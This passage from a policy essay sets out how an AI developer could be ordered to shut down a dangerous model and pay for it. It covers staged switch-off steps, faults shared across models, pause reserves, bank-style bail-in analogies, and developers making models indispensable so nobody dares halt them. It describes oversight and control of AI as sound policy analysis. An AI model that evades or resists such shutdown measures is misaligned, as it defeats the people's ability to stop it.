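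Arden can use the rule for ordering a stop each day during the fourth stage. Suppose an immediate switch-off would cost the critical users $40 million for each day that their fallbacks were not ready, and the worst harm restricted A2 could do is $20 billion. The daily threshold is $40 million divided by $20 billion, or 0.2 per cent. Arden should keep serving these users if the testers put the probability of that harm at 0.1 per cent a day, but switch A2 off at once if new evidence raises it to 0.5 per cent. The plan should therefore allow Arden to skip from any stage to the last. Anthropic's customers had no staged warning in June 2026, and an authority might again have to demand an immediate stop.

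To switch off A2, Arden's security staff must close the public service, stop every server running the model, revoke the credentials of all its agents, confirm that the cloud companies and government users have stopped their copies, and search for traffic that suggests they missed a copy. They might then erase every copy except one, which would be encrypted, kept offline, and impossible for any one person to open alone. Investigators may need that copy to understand the fault. Erasing it too would remove the risk of theft but make a repair, or a restart after a false alarm, much harder.

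### When the fault is wider than one model

The order in the table works because A1 is a safe place to send customers and Arden's own systems are trustworthy. If either condition fails, following it could make matters worse.

| Location of the fault | First action | Where users go | What stops last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Freeze its internal agents and any training that uses it | An older model | Restricted service for critical users |
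| All the developer's models | Freeze every internal agent and all training | Rivals' models without the fault, ordinary software or staff | The least capable model that critical users can manage with |
| The company's security | Isolate the weights and replace credentials | They stay if their service is clean; otherwise they use their own fallback | Monitoring, and the team guarding the weights |

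If the fault is in all of Arden's models, moving customers to A1 wastes 60 hours and leaves them with a dangerous model. Arden would have to skip the third stage and immediately warn customers that they need a fallback outside the company. But nobody may know at first how far the fault extends, so the plan should record whether Arden's models share training data, tools or an earlier version, all of which Mehta counts as links between AI systems. If A1 and A2 have the same origin, Arden should test A1 before moving anyone to it, and use that time to start preparing customers to switch to an outside fallback in case A1 has the fault too.

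In a security failure, the urgent task is to keep the intruder away from the weights. Starting thousands of A1 servers during a break-in would create more copies to steal and heavy network traffic that could hide the theft. Replacing all the credentials at once would lock out the intruder but could also lock out Arden's engineers. The engineers need emergency accounts on a separate system, and printed instructions in case the company's network is unavailable. If the intruder might be an employee, two people from different teams should have to approve each important step.

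Closing the public service may achieve little if a thief already has the weights, because the thief can run the model elsewhere while Bexley's hospitals lose access to it. Arden would have a stronger reason to close the service if the intruder had altered the model or could read customers' records. The plan needs to treat these cases separately, so that Arden does not cut off the hospitals simply because closing the service is the most visible thing it can do.

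### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks mostly specify when a company would add safeguards or hold back a model. According to Mengesha, Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which set off an alert when a model nears a dangerous ability. All three companies test for such abilities and monitor models after release. Mengesha writes that the frameworks firmly commit the companies to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing, and that they name the bodies that decide.

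The commitments differ in how early they apply. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model in the High category needs adequate safeguards before release, while one in the Critical category also needs them during development. The Critical category is therefore more relevant to stopping a training run. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, went further by committing the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

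Anthropic removed its pause pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Mehta notes that the new version replaced the earlier commitments to pause or halt with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes some sense because a developer that pauses alone may lose business to a less careful rival, but if every developer reasons this way, each can wait for another to stop first.

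Mengesha similarly criticizes another Anthropic provision, which would let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without them. The provision is a clear if-then rule of the kind the registry would collect, but it responds to danger by relaxing a commitment and does nothing to limit the damage.

Mehta concludes that the loss of the pause pledge makes a formal equivalent of the living will more necessary. Even a firm pledge would have been only part of one, because a developer that had promised to stop would still need to locate the copies of its model, revoke its agents' passwords and warn users such as hospitals. An authority could require a developer to prepare for these tasks whether or not it had promised to pause. Arden, for example, could have to keep 600 servers' worth of capacity ready for the first customers to move, even if it believed that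 stopping A2 would never be justified.

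## Making a shutdown affordable for the developer

Arden would need money as well as spare servers to get through a shutdown, because its income would fall while it still had to pay for chips, electricity and staff. A company that expects a shutdown to ruin it will resist one. Large banks now have to arrange in advance who will pay if they fail, and some of those arrangements could work for an AI developer.

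### How banks fund their own failure

A bank's first protection against losses is its equity, the money that belongs to its shareholders. If its loans lose value, the shareholders' stake shrinks by the same amount, and nobody else loses money until that stake is gone. Every bank must have a minimum amount of equity, and the largest banks must also meet a surcharge based on their score for systemic importance.

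The largest banks must also issue bonds that an authority can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. Regulators call this bail-in, because the bank's own creditors pay for the rescue. These bonds and the bank's equity make up its loss-absorbing capacity. The Financial Stability Board's 2015 standard set the minimum for global banks at 18 per cent of risk-weighted assets from January 2022, with Chinese banks allowed until 2028. Risk-weighted assets count a safe government bond at little or nothing and an ordinary business loan at roughly its full value. Loss-absorbing capacity must also equal at least 6.75 per cent of a broader measure that ignores risk. The surcharge and other capital buffers come on top of the 18 per cent.

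The bonds must be long-term claims that investors cannot cash in at short notice, because otherwise the protection would disappear as soon as the bank got into trouble. The FSB also recommends ranking them below the debts that keep the bank's critical functions going, so that an authority can cancel the bonds without interrupting those functions.

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets, which come to $100 billion after risk-weighting. It needs $18 billion of loss-absorbing capacity and, in this example, $4 billion of buffers. It has $10 billion of equity and $12 billion of bonds. Then it loses $14 billion on its loans.

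| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 200 | 186 | 186 |
| Deposits | 178 | 178 | 178 |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | 10 | −4 | 8 |

The loss wipes out the shareholders and leaves the bank owing $4 billion more than it owns. The authority cancels $4 billion of the bonds and converts the other $8 billion into shares. The bondholders now own a bank with $8 billion of equity, and the depositors have lost nothing. A loss of more than $22 billion would have reached the depositors unless someone else paid. The FSB mentions resolution funds, deposit insurance funds and, as a last resort, public money that other banks later repay.

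Bail-in cancels debts but brings in no cash, so a bank with healthy accounts can still run out of money if its depositors keep leaving. This is why the cash estimates in American living wills matter. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements in March 2023 but lost deposits so quickly that it needed emergency loans from the Swiss central bank. The Swiss authorities then arranged its sale to UBS instead of using its resolution plan. They cancelled about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds while its shareholders received about 3 billion, although investors normally expect shareholders to lose everything first.

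An AI developer ordered to stop would probably have a problem like Credit Suisse's. Its assets might still be worth more than its debts, but it would need cash every month.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's bills are the easiest to study because the company listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. It expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on a confidential draft prospectus seen in September. About 80 per cent of this was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers. Spread evenly over 40 quarters, that 80 per cent comes to about $10.4 billion a quarter.

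The total has since risen to $895.4 billion, including $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to an amended filing Anthropic made on 2 November, reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The commitments run until 2045, and Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes them as deals that Anthropic largely cannot back out of. For a stop that happens soon, the better figure is $17.5 billion a quarter, based on the $70 billion due in the first year. Spreading the total evenly to 2045 would give a little under $12 billion a quarter.

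IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned that the $518 billion and another estimate of $807 billion were not interchangeable, because they combined different kinds of contract. The $895.4 billion has a similar problem, because it appears to include up to $120.5 billion for computers from SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic could cancel most of an earlier, smaller version of that deal with 90 days' notice.

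The quarterly bill is growing quickly, whichever total one uses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The quarterly payments now due are almost four times as large. An authority that estimated in the spring how much Anthropic would need to survive a shutdown would have had to redo the estimate by the autumn.

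### What a three-month stop would cost

A shutdown would cost Anthropic the revenue it gives up, less any expenses it avoids, and this loss affects whether it wants to stop. Adding fixed payments to the loss would count some of the money twice, because Anthropic has to make those payments whether or not it stops. The cash it needs is a separate amount, equal to all the bills still due less whatever revenue continues, and it affects whether Anthropic can afford to stop.

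The estimates below rest on five assumptions:

- Annualised revenue stays at $81 billion, the rate on 31 October given in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), which makes $20.25 billion a quarter.
- Fixed computing payments are $17.5 billion a quarter, and no supplier waives them.
- Partner fees and marketing take 19 per cent of revenue, as they did in the first half of the year by Tom's Hardware's figures, and fall in line with it.
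- Staff and everything else cost $2 billion a quarter, a guess made for this example.
- If only the newest models stop, customers who move to older ones still bring in 60 per cent of the usual revenue, which is also a guess.

| What stops for three months | Revenue that continues | Loss caused by the stop | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $20.3 billion | None at first | $3.1 billion |
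| The newest models | $12.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $9.7 billion |
| All public service | None | $16.4 billion | $19.5 billion |

Anthropic would need the $3.1 billion in the first row even if it didn't stop, because its computing payments are rising ahead of the revenue they are meant to produce. Its revenue is growing fast, with the annualized figure up $10 billion in October alone, so a stop in 2027 could cost much more than the table shows.

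Stopping only the training looks very cheap. At least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use, so a freeze would leave a large part of its computers idle. But the company says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use some of the idle chips to serve them, and its revenue might rise for a while. The main drawback would still be that a rival might gain a lead.

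A lasting loss of customers could also outweigh everything in the table. If a fifth of the revenue never returned after a full stop, Anthropic would lose about $3.3 billion in each later quarter, after savings. After five quarters, these losses would add up to as much as the loss from the stop itself. This may help explain why Anthropic does not want to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

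Anthropic could pay for a three-month stop. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It then sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned a private sale of another $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together, the two sales would raise about $105 billion before fees, bringing the total to $237 billion, enough to cover costs of $19.5 billion a quarter for three years. Once the computers on order arrive, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year. At that rate, the money would last just over two years.

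This estimate is generous, because Anthropic raised the money to build and run more models. Lenders may also react before the cash runs out. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could make it more likely to default under its financing agreements. Still, an official deciding whether to order a short shutdown should not assume it would bankrupt the company.

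OpenAI's position is harder to judge. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reports that it had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations by November 2025. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion in October 2026, based on one unnamed Reuters source. If OpenAI had to pay $1 trillion in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe $25 billion a quarter, against quarterly revenue of $12.5 billion. But OpenAI has not published a schedule comparable to Anthropic's, and it expects partners to share the cost of Stargate, its largest building programme, so the $25 billion may be far too high. An authority would need to see the contracts to judge how long OpenAI could last without income.

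### Six ways to pay

Anthropic has an unusually large amount of cash, and another developer might have much less. An authority could ensure that money is available to cover a shutdown in several ways, which differ in who bears the loss.

| Method | Who bears the loss | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve for pauses | The developer's shareholders | The developer spends it first, or the stop outlasts it |
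| Suppliers suspend payment | Chip and cloud companies, and their lenders | A supplier goes bankrupt |
| Debt that converts | Bondholders, and existing shareholders whose stake shrinks | Conversion brings in no cash |
| Insurance | Insurers, and developers through premiums | The insurer disputes the claim or cannot pay several at once |
| Industry fund | All the developers | One fault stops them all |
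| Public compensation | Taxpayers | Developers take more risk, or officials avoid the expense |

A cash reserve is the simplest option because the developer can use it on the day of the order. An authority could require enough to cover the next three months of fixed payments and wages, held in safe assets that the developer could use only during an ordered stop. The requirement would rise automatically with each new computing contract. For Anthropic, it would be about $19.5 billion. Holding that reserve would cost about $880 million a year, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, if the company borrows at 8.5 per cent, roughly the yield thezvi gives for its junior debt, and safe assets pay 4 per cent.

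The reserve is still the developer's own money, so spending it hurts shareholders as much as any other spending would. A developer with a reserve can't claim that a short halt would ruin it, but it still may not want to halt.

Suspending payments to suppliers would remove the developer's largest expense, but Anthropic's known contracts do not provide for this. If it spends less than it promised with Google, it has to pay the difference, and Reuters reported similar terms for Amazon. It can cancel the Microsoft agreement only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it. Many commercial contracts excuse a company from performing when a government order prevents it, but those clauses often do not excuse it from paying. An opinion article in Common Dreams proposes that Congress give an authority power to pause training or deployment "that no take-or-pay contract can override".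 Such contracts require the customer to pay even for what it does not use.

The suppliers would then have idle computers and debts of their own. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding and the price the equipment fetches. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $9 billion to bring their total to $29 billion, and they would lose the remaining $11 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial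 system. Stopping an AI model could become a problem for banks if a suspension of payments ended in defaults.

The losses would be smaller if suppliers could rent the idle computers to someone else during the shutdown. That is easier with Nvidia's chips, which most developers can use, than with the specialised Google chips that Broadcom produces. The SpaceX deal shows that some suppliers will accept flexible terms. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the 90-day notice still applies and the $17.5 billion includes these payments, Anthropic could cut its bills by $9.3 billion a quarter after the notice period. But it would lose the computers permanently, and a competitor might take them. A right to suspend payments and get the computers back later would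 make Anthropic less reluctant to stop.

A developer could adapt bail-in from banking by issuing debt that converts into shares, but this suits insolvency better than a pause. Suppose a developer has $40 billion of bonds that pay 9 per cent interest and convert when an authority orders a stop. Conversion would cancel the debt but save only $900 million of interest in a quarter, while a developer with Anthropic's bills would need $19.5 billion. Bondholders would also have a reason to fight the order in court. But they would demand higher interest from a developer whose model seemed likely to be stopped, which would give its managers a reason to be careful.

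Anthropic already has an arrangement with Broadcom that comes closer to solving the cash problem. It can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash for some of its quarterly lease payments. The notes normally pay 9 per cent interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert them into shares at 15 per cent below the market price. A stop would reduce revenue and so could trigger these worse terms. A regulator could require such contracts to disregard revenue lost because of an ordered stop, so that the developer could make lease payments in notes without being penalised for obeying the order.

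Insurance against a stop would be much more manageable than insurance against a catastrophe. If the chance of a three-month stop were 2 per cent a year and the policy paid $19.5 billion, the expected claim would be $390 million a year. Insurers would charge more than that because they have little experience from which to estimate the chance. They would probably also exclude stops caused by the developer's negligence, and a dispute over fault could delay payment until after the developer needed it.

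An industry fund spreads the cost of a shutdown among developers, but it works badly when their models share a fault. If five developers each needed $20 billion to stop for three months, a $20 billion fund could support one of them, but a danger found in all five models would require $100 billion. A levy on rivals after the shutdown could also raise the money if only one developer stops, because its customers would move to those rivals and increase their revenue. If all five stop, none would have extra revenue to pay the levy.

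Public compensation could cover even that case. It is fairest when an authority orders a stop and later finds that the model was safe, because the developer has lost money to a precaution that benefited everyone. But if the government always paid for lost profits, a developer could build a risky model knowing that it would earn money whether or not the model ran. Officials might also hesitate to order a stop that would use up their budget. In 2025, the White House's top AI official ruled out a federal bailout. Compensation should therefore cover only fixed costs, and the developer should repay it if investigators find that it ignored signs of danger.

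A sensible arrangement would combine these methods according to how long the shutdown lasts. The developer's own reserve would cover the first three months, while suppliers looked for other users for their computers. After that, the developer would stop paying for computers that suppliers had rented to others, and an industry levy could help suppliers that had not found anyone. Converting debt would be worthwhile only if the shutdown was permanent and the developer owed more than the remaining business was worth.

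### The harm that no reserve can cover

Bank capital absorbs losses that have already happened, such as the $14 billion the bank lost on its loans in the example above, whereas a pause reserve pays the developer's suppliers and staff while the model is off. If the model seriously harms people before the authority acts, they get nothing from the reserve.

Even if the law did let victims claim the reserve, it would be too small. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, $19.5 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Common Dreams article makes the more basic objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can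 pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if many people have died.

The buffers in Mehta's adaptation of the Basel rules consist of safety work and restrictions on the model. One measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weightings, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's weights, but as 200 if they have to use the public interface. A developer with a low total would need more outside audits or tighter limits on the tools its model could use. These requirements should make harm less likely, but they would not help the developer pay Google or Broadcom during a stop.

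An authority should therefore base a pause reserve on the developer's bills and the time investigators would need to find a fault and test a repair, perhaps three months. It should not reduce the reserve because the developer has liability insurance. Nor should it accept the reserve as a substitute for safety testing, since setting aside $19.5 billion means a developer can afford to wait for the investigators but does not make its model any safer.

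## Keeping designation from becoming a promise of rescue

A developer that expects the government to rescue it has little reason to keep a reserve for a shutdown, and one that expects nobody to order a shutdown has even less. Designation could encourage either belief, because it is an official statement that many others would suffer if the company stopped operating. Banks have had a version of this problem since the US government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, and economists have tried to measure how much banks gain from the expectation of a rescue.

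### Why an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper

Lenders charge a bank extra interest, called the spread, to cover the risk that it will not repay them. In slightly different notation, the IMF (2014) writes the spread as

spread = q × [b × S + (1 − b) × L].

Here q is the chance each year that the bank gets into distress, and b is the chance that the government would then rescue it. Lenders lose a share S of their money if there is a rescue and a larger share L if there is not.

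Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of distress each year, and its lenders would lose nothing in a rescue and 60 per cent of their money without one. If lenders expect no rescue, the spread, or extra interest, needed to cover their expected losses is 2 per cent of 60 per cent, or 120 basis points. If they think a rescue is 75 per cent likely, the spread falls to 30 basis points. On $500 billion of debt, the bank saves $4.5 billion a year. Economists call this subsidy implicit because the government has neither promised nor paid anything.

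The expected rescue also means that the bank's borrowing costs rise less when it takes more risk. If its chance of distress doubles to 4 per cent, lenders who expect no rescue raise the spread by 120 basis points, while those who think a rescue 75 per cent likely raise it by only 30. A smaller bank can get the same discount by growing until the state would have to save it, so the IMF warns that banks may grow larger than efficiency justifies.

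### How large the subsidy has been

Simply comparing the spreads on large and small banks' bonds can hide the subsidy if the large banks take more risk. If the large bank in the example raises its chance of distress to 8 per cent, it pays 120 basis points, the same as a careful small bank that nobody would rescue. The comparison would show no subsidy, although the large bank would have to pay 480 basis points if nobody expected a rescue. The IMF found a similar pattern in the United States, where large banks appeared to pay more than others for most of 2003–13. When it compared them only with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, the large banks had an advantage.

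The IMF preferred two other methods. One uses credit ratings. Agencies rate a bank's own strength and add an uplift for the help they expect it to receive. The IMF converts the uplift into basis points using the historical relationship between ratings and bond spreads. But agencies can be slow to change their ratings.

The other method comes from option pricing, the mathematics of contracts that pay out only if a price passes a certain level. A bank's shares resemble such a contract, because shareholders keep whatever the assets are worth above the debts and get nothing if they are worth less. An analyst can use share prices to estimate the bank's chance of distress, then calculate what a credit default swap, a form of insurance on the bank's debt, would cost if nobody expected a rescue. Rescues mainly protect lenders, so expecting one lowers the price of the swap much more than it raises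 the price of the shares. If the swap should cost 100 basis points and actually costs 40, the subsidy is 60 basis points. This method underestimates the subsidy if shareholders also expect the state to save them, as it partly did in 2008.

| Region | Subsidy in 2013, from option pricing | Subsidy in 2013, from credit ratings | Yearly value to the largest banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 90 basis points | 60 basis points | $90–300 billion |
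| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 | $20–110 billion |
| Japan | 60 | 25 | $25–110 billion |
| United States | 15 | 15 | $15–70 billion |

The two methods often disagree, so the dollar ranges are wide. The American figure had fallen far below its crisis peak, but ratings still implied a subsidy of about 75 basis points for an American bank close to failure. Investors apparently thought a large bank had become less likely to need a rescue, but were almost as sure as before that it would get one if it did.

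*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, used bond spreads but adjusted for differences in risk. For each year from 2006 to 2013, it used 42 statistical models to compare the borrowing costs of a bank with $1 trillion of assets and a bank with $10 billion. In all 42 models, the larger bank borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, it paid more from 2011 to 2013. But when the GAO assumed that credit risk was as high as in the crisis, the results suggested that the larger bank might have had an advantage in those later years too.

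Both sides of the American debate claimed support from these results. A Treasury official, in a statement carried by American Banker, said they reflected the market's recognition that Dodd-Frank had ended too big to fail "as a matter of law". The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform emphasised in its *AFR Statement on GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014) that the advantage would probably return when risk rose.

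The pandemic tested that prediction. The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) found that large banks' advantage had fallen since 2012 but was not significantly below its pre-2007 level. When the FSB extended four of its studies into 2020, all four showed the advantage rising again, and in two the rise was statistically significant. One of those two, based on share prices, put it at 50 to 80 basis points between March and August.

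The newest estimate shows a much larger change. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that after the crisis the largest American banks paid spreads on wholesale debt about 170 per cent higher than before it at the same risk of insolvency, so a spread of 50 basis points would have become 135. The Australian National University, where two of the three work, reports that their data run from 2001 to 2022 and that the perceived chance of a failing bank getting no bailout more than doubled. The FSB's results are less encouraging partly because it used other methods and covered more countries. The FSB also cautions that investors underestimated risk before 2007, which makes those years a poor baseline. The new data end just before the deposit guarantees of March 2023.

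Johnson (2014) considers the IMF's estimates of very large banks' borrowing discount conservative and puts it at up to 100 basis points. He argues, however, that the risk-taking it encourages does far more damage to the economy than the discount itself. An AI developer that took more risk because it felt protected could likewise do harm far greater than what it saved.

### What a place on the list tells investors

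Critics of designation worry that investors will treat a list of systemically important firms as a list of firms the state will save. Some evidence supports this worry. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, studied how shares in the world's 300 largest banks reacted to 12 announcements about the new rules. The rules reduced the value of the banks they covered, but designation partly offset the loss. Swiss Finance Institute (2015), summarising the research, suggests that investors did not believe governments would let the named banks fail. Banks with more government ownership gained less from the announcement, presumably because investors already expected the state to support them.

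The opposite view is that designation makes a rescue less likely, because it brings extra capital and a plan for winding the bank down. *The Market Impact of Systemic Risk Capital Surcharges* (2020) found that insuring a bank's debt became more expensive after regulators announced a higher surcharge for it, and cheaper after a lower one. If investors had taken the higher surcharge as a stronger guarantee, insurance should have become cheaper. But the effect soon disappeared. The FSB reviewed several studies of this kind, including the one by Moenninghoff and colleagues, and concluded that investors have generally reacted to reforms and designations as if a bailout had become less likely.

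These findings are compatible if the label slightly raises expected support and the rules lower it by more. The FSB's best evidence for the rules is that, since 2014, insuring a parent company's debt has become more expensive relative to insuring the debt of the banks it owns. This is what one would expect if investors believe that the parent's creditors would take the losses. Large banks' funding advantage is also smaller in countries that have adopted more of the resolution rules, though this is only a correlation.

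Investors can still expect the government to rescue a firm it has not designated, because it protected depositors at both Continental and Silicon Valley Bank without having designated either. American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014) attributes this expectation to officials' discretion and describes a history of erratic federal help for large and small firms, including some outside finance.

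Designating an AI developer as systemically important would be most dangerous before the authority is able to stop the company, because lenders and customers would learn that the government considers it indispensable and has no plan for doing without it. The authority should therefore have the developer's duties and the procedure for stopping it ready on the day the designation is published. It should also forbid the developer from advertising the designation, since a hospital might take it as a mark of quality and rely on the model even more.

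### When nobody dares to order the stop

Financial moral hazard arises when lenders expect a bailout. An AI developer may also have what could be called safety moral hazard, in which its managers take more risks with a model, or try to make it indispensable, because they expect that nobody will dare to halt it. This can happen without any public money, even at a very profitable company whose managers rightly expect no help if it goes bankrupt.

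The earlier example shows how much this could be worth. A stop would cost $50 billion and the possible harm was $1 trillion, so the threshold for a stop was a 5 per cent chance of that harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that evidence strong enough to meet that threshold will appear in the coming year. If a three-month stop would cost the developer $16.4 billion, roughly the estimate for Anthropic's whole public service, its expected loss is $1.64 billion.

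Now suppose the developer encourages its customers to depend on the model until stopping it would cost $200 billion. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, and the chance of evidence strong enough to meet it is only 2 per cent. Becoming harder to stop therefore cuts the developer's expected loss by about $1.3 billion a year, to about $330 million.

The second developer also has less reason to make the model safer. Suppose a $500 million testing programme would halve the chance of a stop. The programme would save the first developer $820 million, so it would be worth buying for profit alone. It would save the second developer only about $160 million, which is less than the programme's price, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it.

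An authority could not tell from bond prices how much of this was happening, because lenders would accept lower interest whether they expected a bailout or expected nobody to interrupt the developer's income. The high yield on Anthropic's junior debt shows that its lenders see some risk, but, as with the reckless bank, they may still expect help. An authority could learn more by counting the hospitals and payment firms that have no working fallback and checking whether a developer is increasing or reducing that number.

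### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that there might be a "federal backstop" for the company. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, responded that no bailout was on the table, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had withdrawn the idea. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the episode damaged OpenAI because the company gained more from an unspoken impression that the state would save it than it would from an actual bailout.

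In Leicht's view, that impression helps the company mainly by making partners and lenders feel safer committing to long data-centre projects, and by making politicians hesitate to withdraw the permits and favourable rules it needs. He traces the impression to the stock market's reliance on AI, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and AI's growing importance to the economy and national security. Leicht is writing about government support, but an official considering a safety stop could face the same warnings of a market crash and angry partners. A developer that cultivates such partners to keep its subsidies therefore also protects itself from being halted.

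He doubts that a bailout was ever likely, because OpenAI employs few people, AI is unpopular with voters, and other companies could use OpenAI's chips and data centres. The last is a good reason to let a developer go bankrupt, but it does not make the developer's model easier to stop. A new owner could put the chips to work fairly quickly, but a hospital that had rebuilt its records system around the model might need months to replace the model.

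According to Leicht, Sacks believes America needs AI but not OpenAI in particular. If rivals can take over a failed developer's work, lenders should not expect a rescue. But Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without dragging down much of the industry, and a government can refuse a rescue more easily before a crisis than during one. The IMF suspected in 2014 that investors did not believe official promises to end bailouts. Sacks's refusal of a rescue also leaves open whether the government would halt a dangerous model made by a healthy company.

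In September 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI and its data centres were becoming an ecosystem too big to fail. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, he did not claim that they already were, and wanted the Federal Reserve to find out how the companies, their suppliers and their lenders were connected. This matters when stopping a model, because developers owe so much for computing that halting one developer could hurt banks that have never used its models. The FSB also found that large banks have a greater funding advantage in countries where banking makes up more of the economy. If AI works the same way, lenders could come to expect a rescue as the industry grows, even if no single developer becomes more important.

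### Whether the rules protect large developers

Sacks and others object that rules for AI entrench the largest developers. Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. A duty that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. If lenders took designation as a guarantee of rescue, a designated developer might also borrow more cheaply than its challengers.

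Scaling the obligations to the developer's size answers the first complaint. A start-up with quarterly bills of $10 million would need a three-month reserve of that amount, while Anthropic would need $19.5 billion. An authority could exempt the smallest developers unless their models were dangerous or critical services relied on them. A small company might still pay a higher interest rate than a large one to borrow its reserve, so the authority could let it build one up over several years.

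The record in banking gives little support to the objection that rules aimed at the largest firms entrench them. The FSB found that systemically important banks lost market share at home after the reforms and became less profitable compared with other banks. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, reports that designated banks reduced their lending to American companies, which appear to have borrowed from less affected banks instead. The heavier rules seem to have helped smaller competitors. But those competitors already had the money and licences to lend, whereas a new AI developer would first have to pay for enormous amounts of computing, so it is much less certain that new AI developers would appear.

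### Remedies that would make a stop easier

Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, would use competition law to separate AI developers from the technology companies that own parts of them. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A cloud company that is also a shareholder loses as both supplier and investor when its developer stops, which gives it a second reason to argue against the stop. Without these holdings, a halt would spread less damage through the stock market, but the developer would also lose a rich shareholder that might have supported it during a pause. More importantly, the remedy would reduce only the financial harm from a stop, because selling Microsoft's shares would not give hospitals a fallback.

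Sharma also opposes proposals for the government to buy stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money by stopping it, and the share-price study of designated banks suggests that investors may already treat public ownership as a form of guarantee.

Another proposal would turn a failed developer into a public utility. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan from the think tank New Consensus rather than a bill in Congress, would create a federal agency to take over systemically important technology companies that become insolvent. The agency would cancel a company's shares, remove its managers and reclaim up to five years of their bonuses. Levies on the AI industry would pay for this. Failed AI laboratories would become public research institutes.

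The plan would give shareholders and managers good reason to avoid insolvency. Lenders would have less reason, because the agency would take on the company's senior debt, which could recreate part of the subsidy that made bank borrowing too cheap. The plan could also make models harder to stop, because it requires uninterrupted service, lets the agency override contractual "kill switches", and allows it to forbid the deletion of model weights. These powers suit a sound model whose owner is bankrupt, but not a dangerous model. Customers who expect the state to keep a model running also have no reason to prepare a fallback. Any such law would need an exception for models that a safety authority has halted. Even with that exception, the threat of conversion would not deter the managers of a profitable developer from continuing to make their model indispensable.

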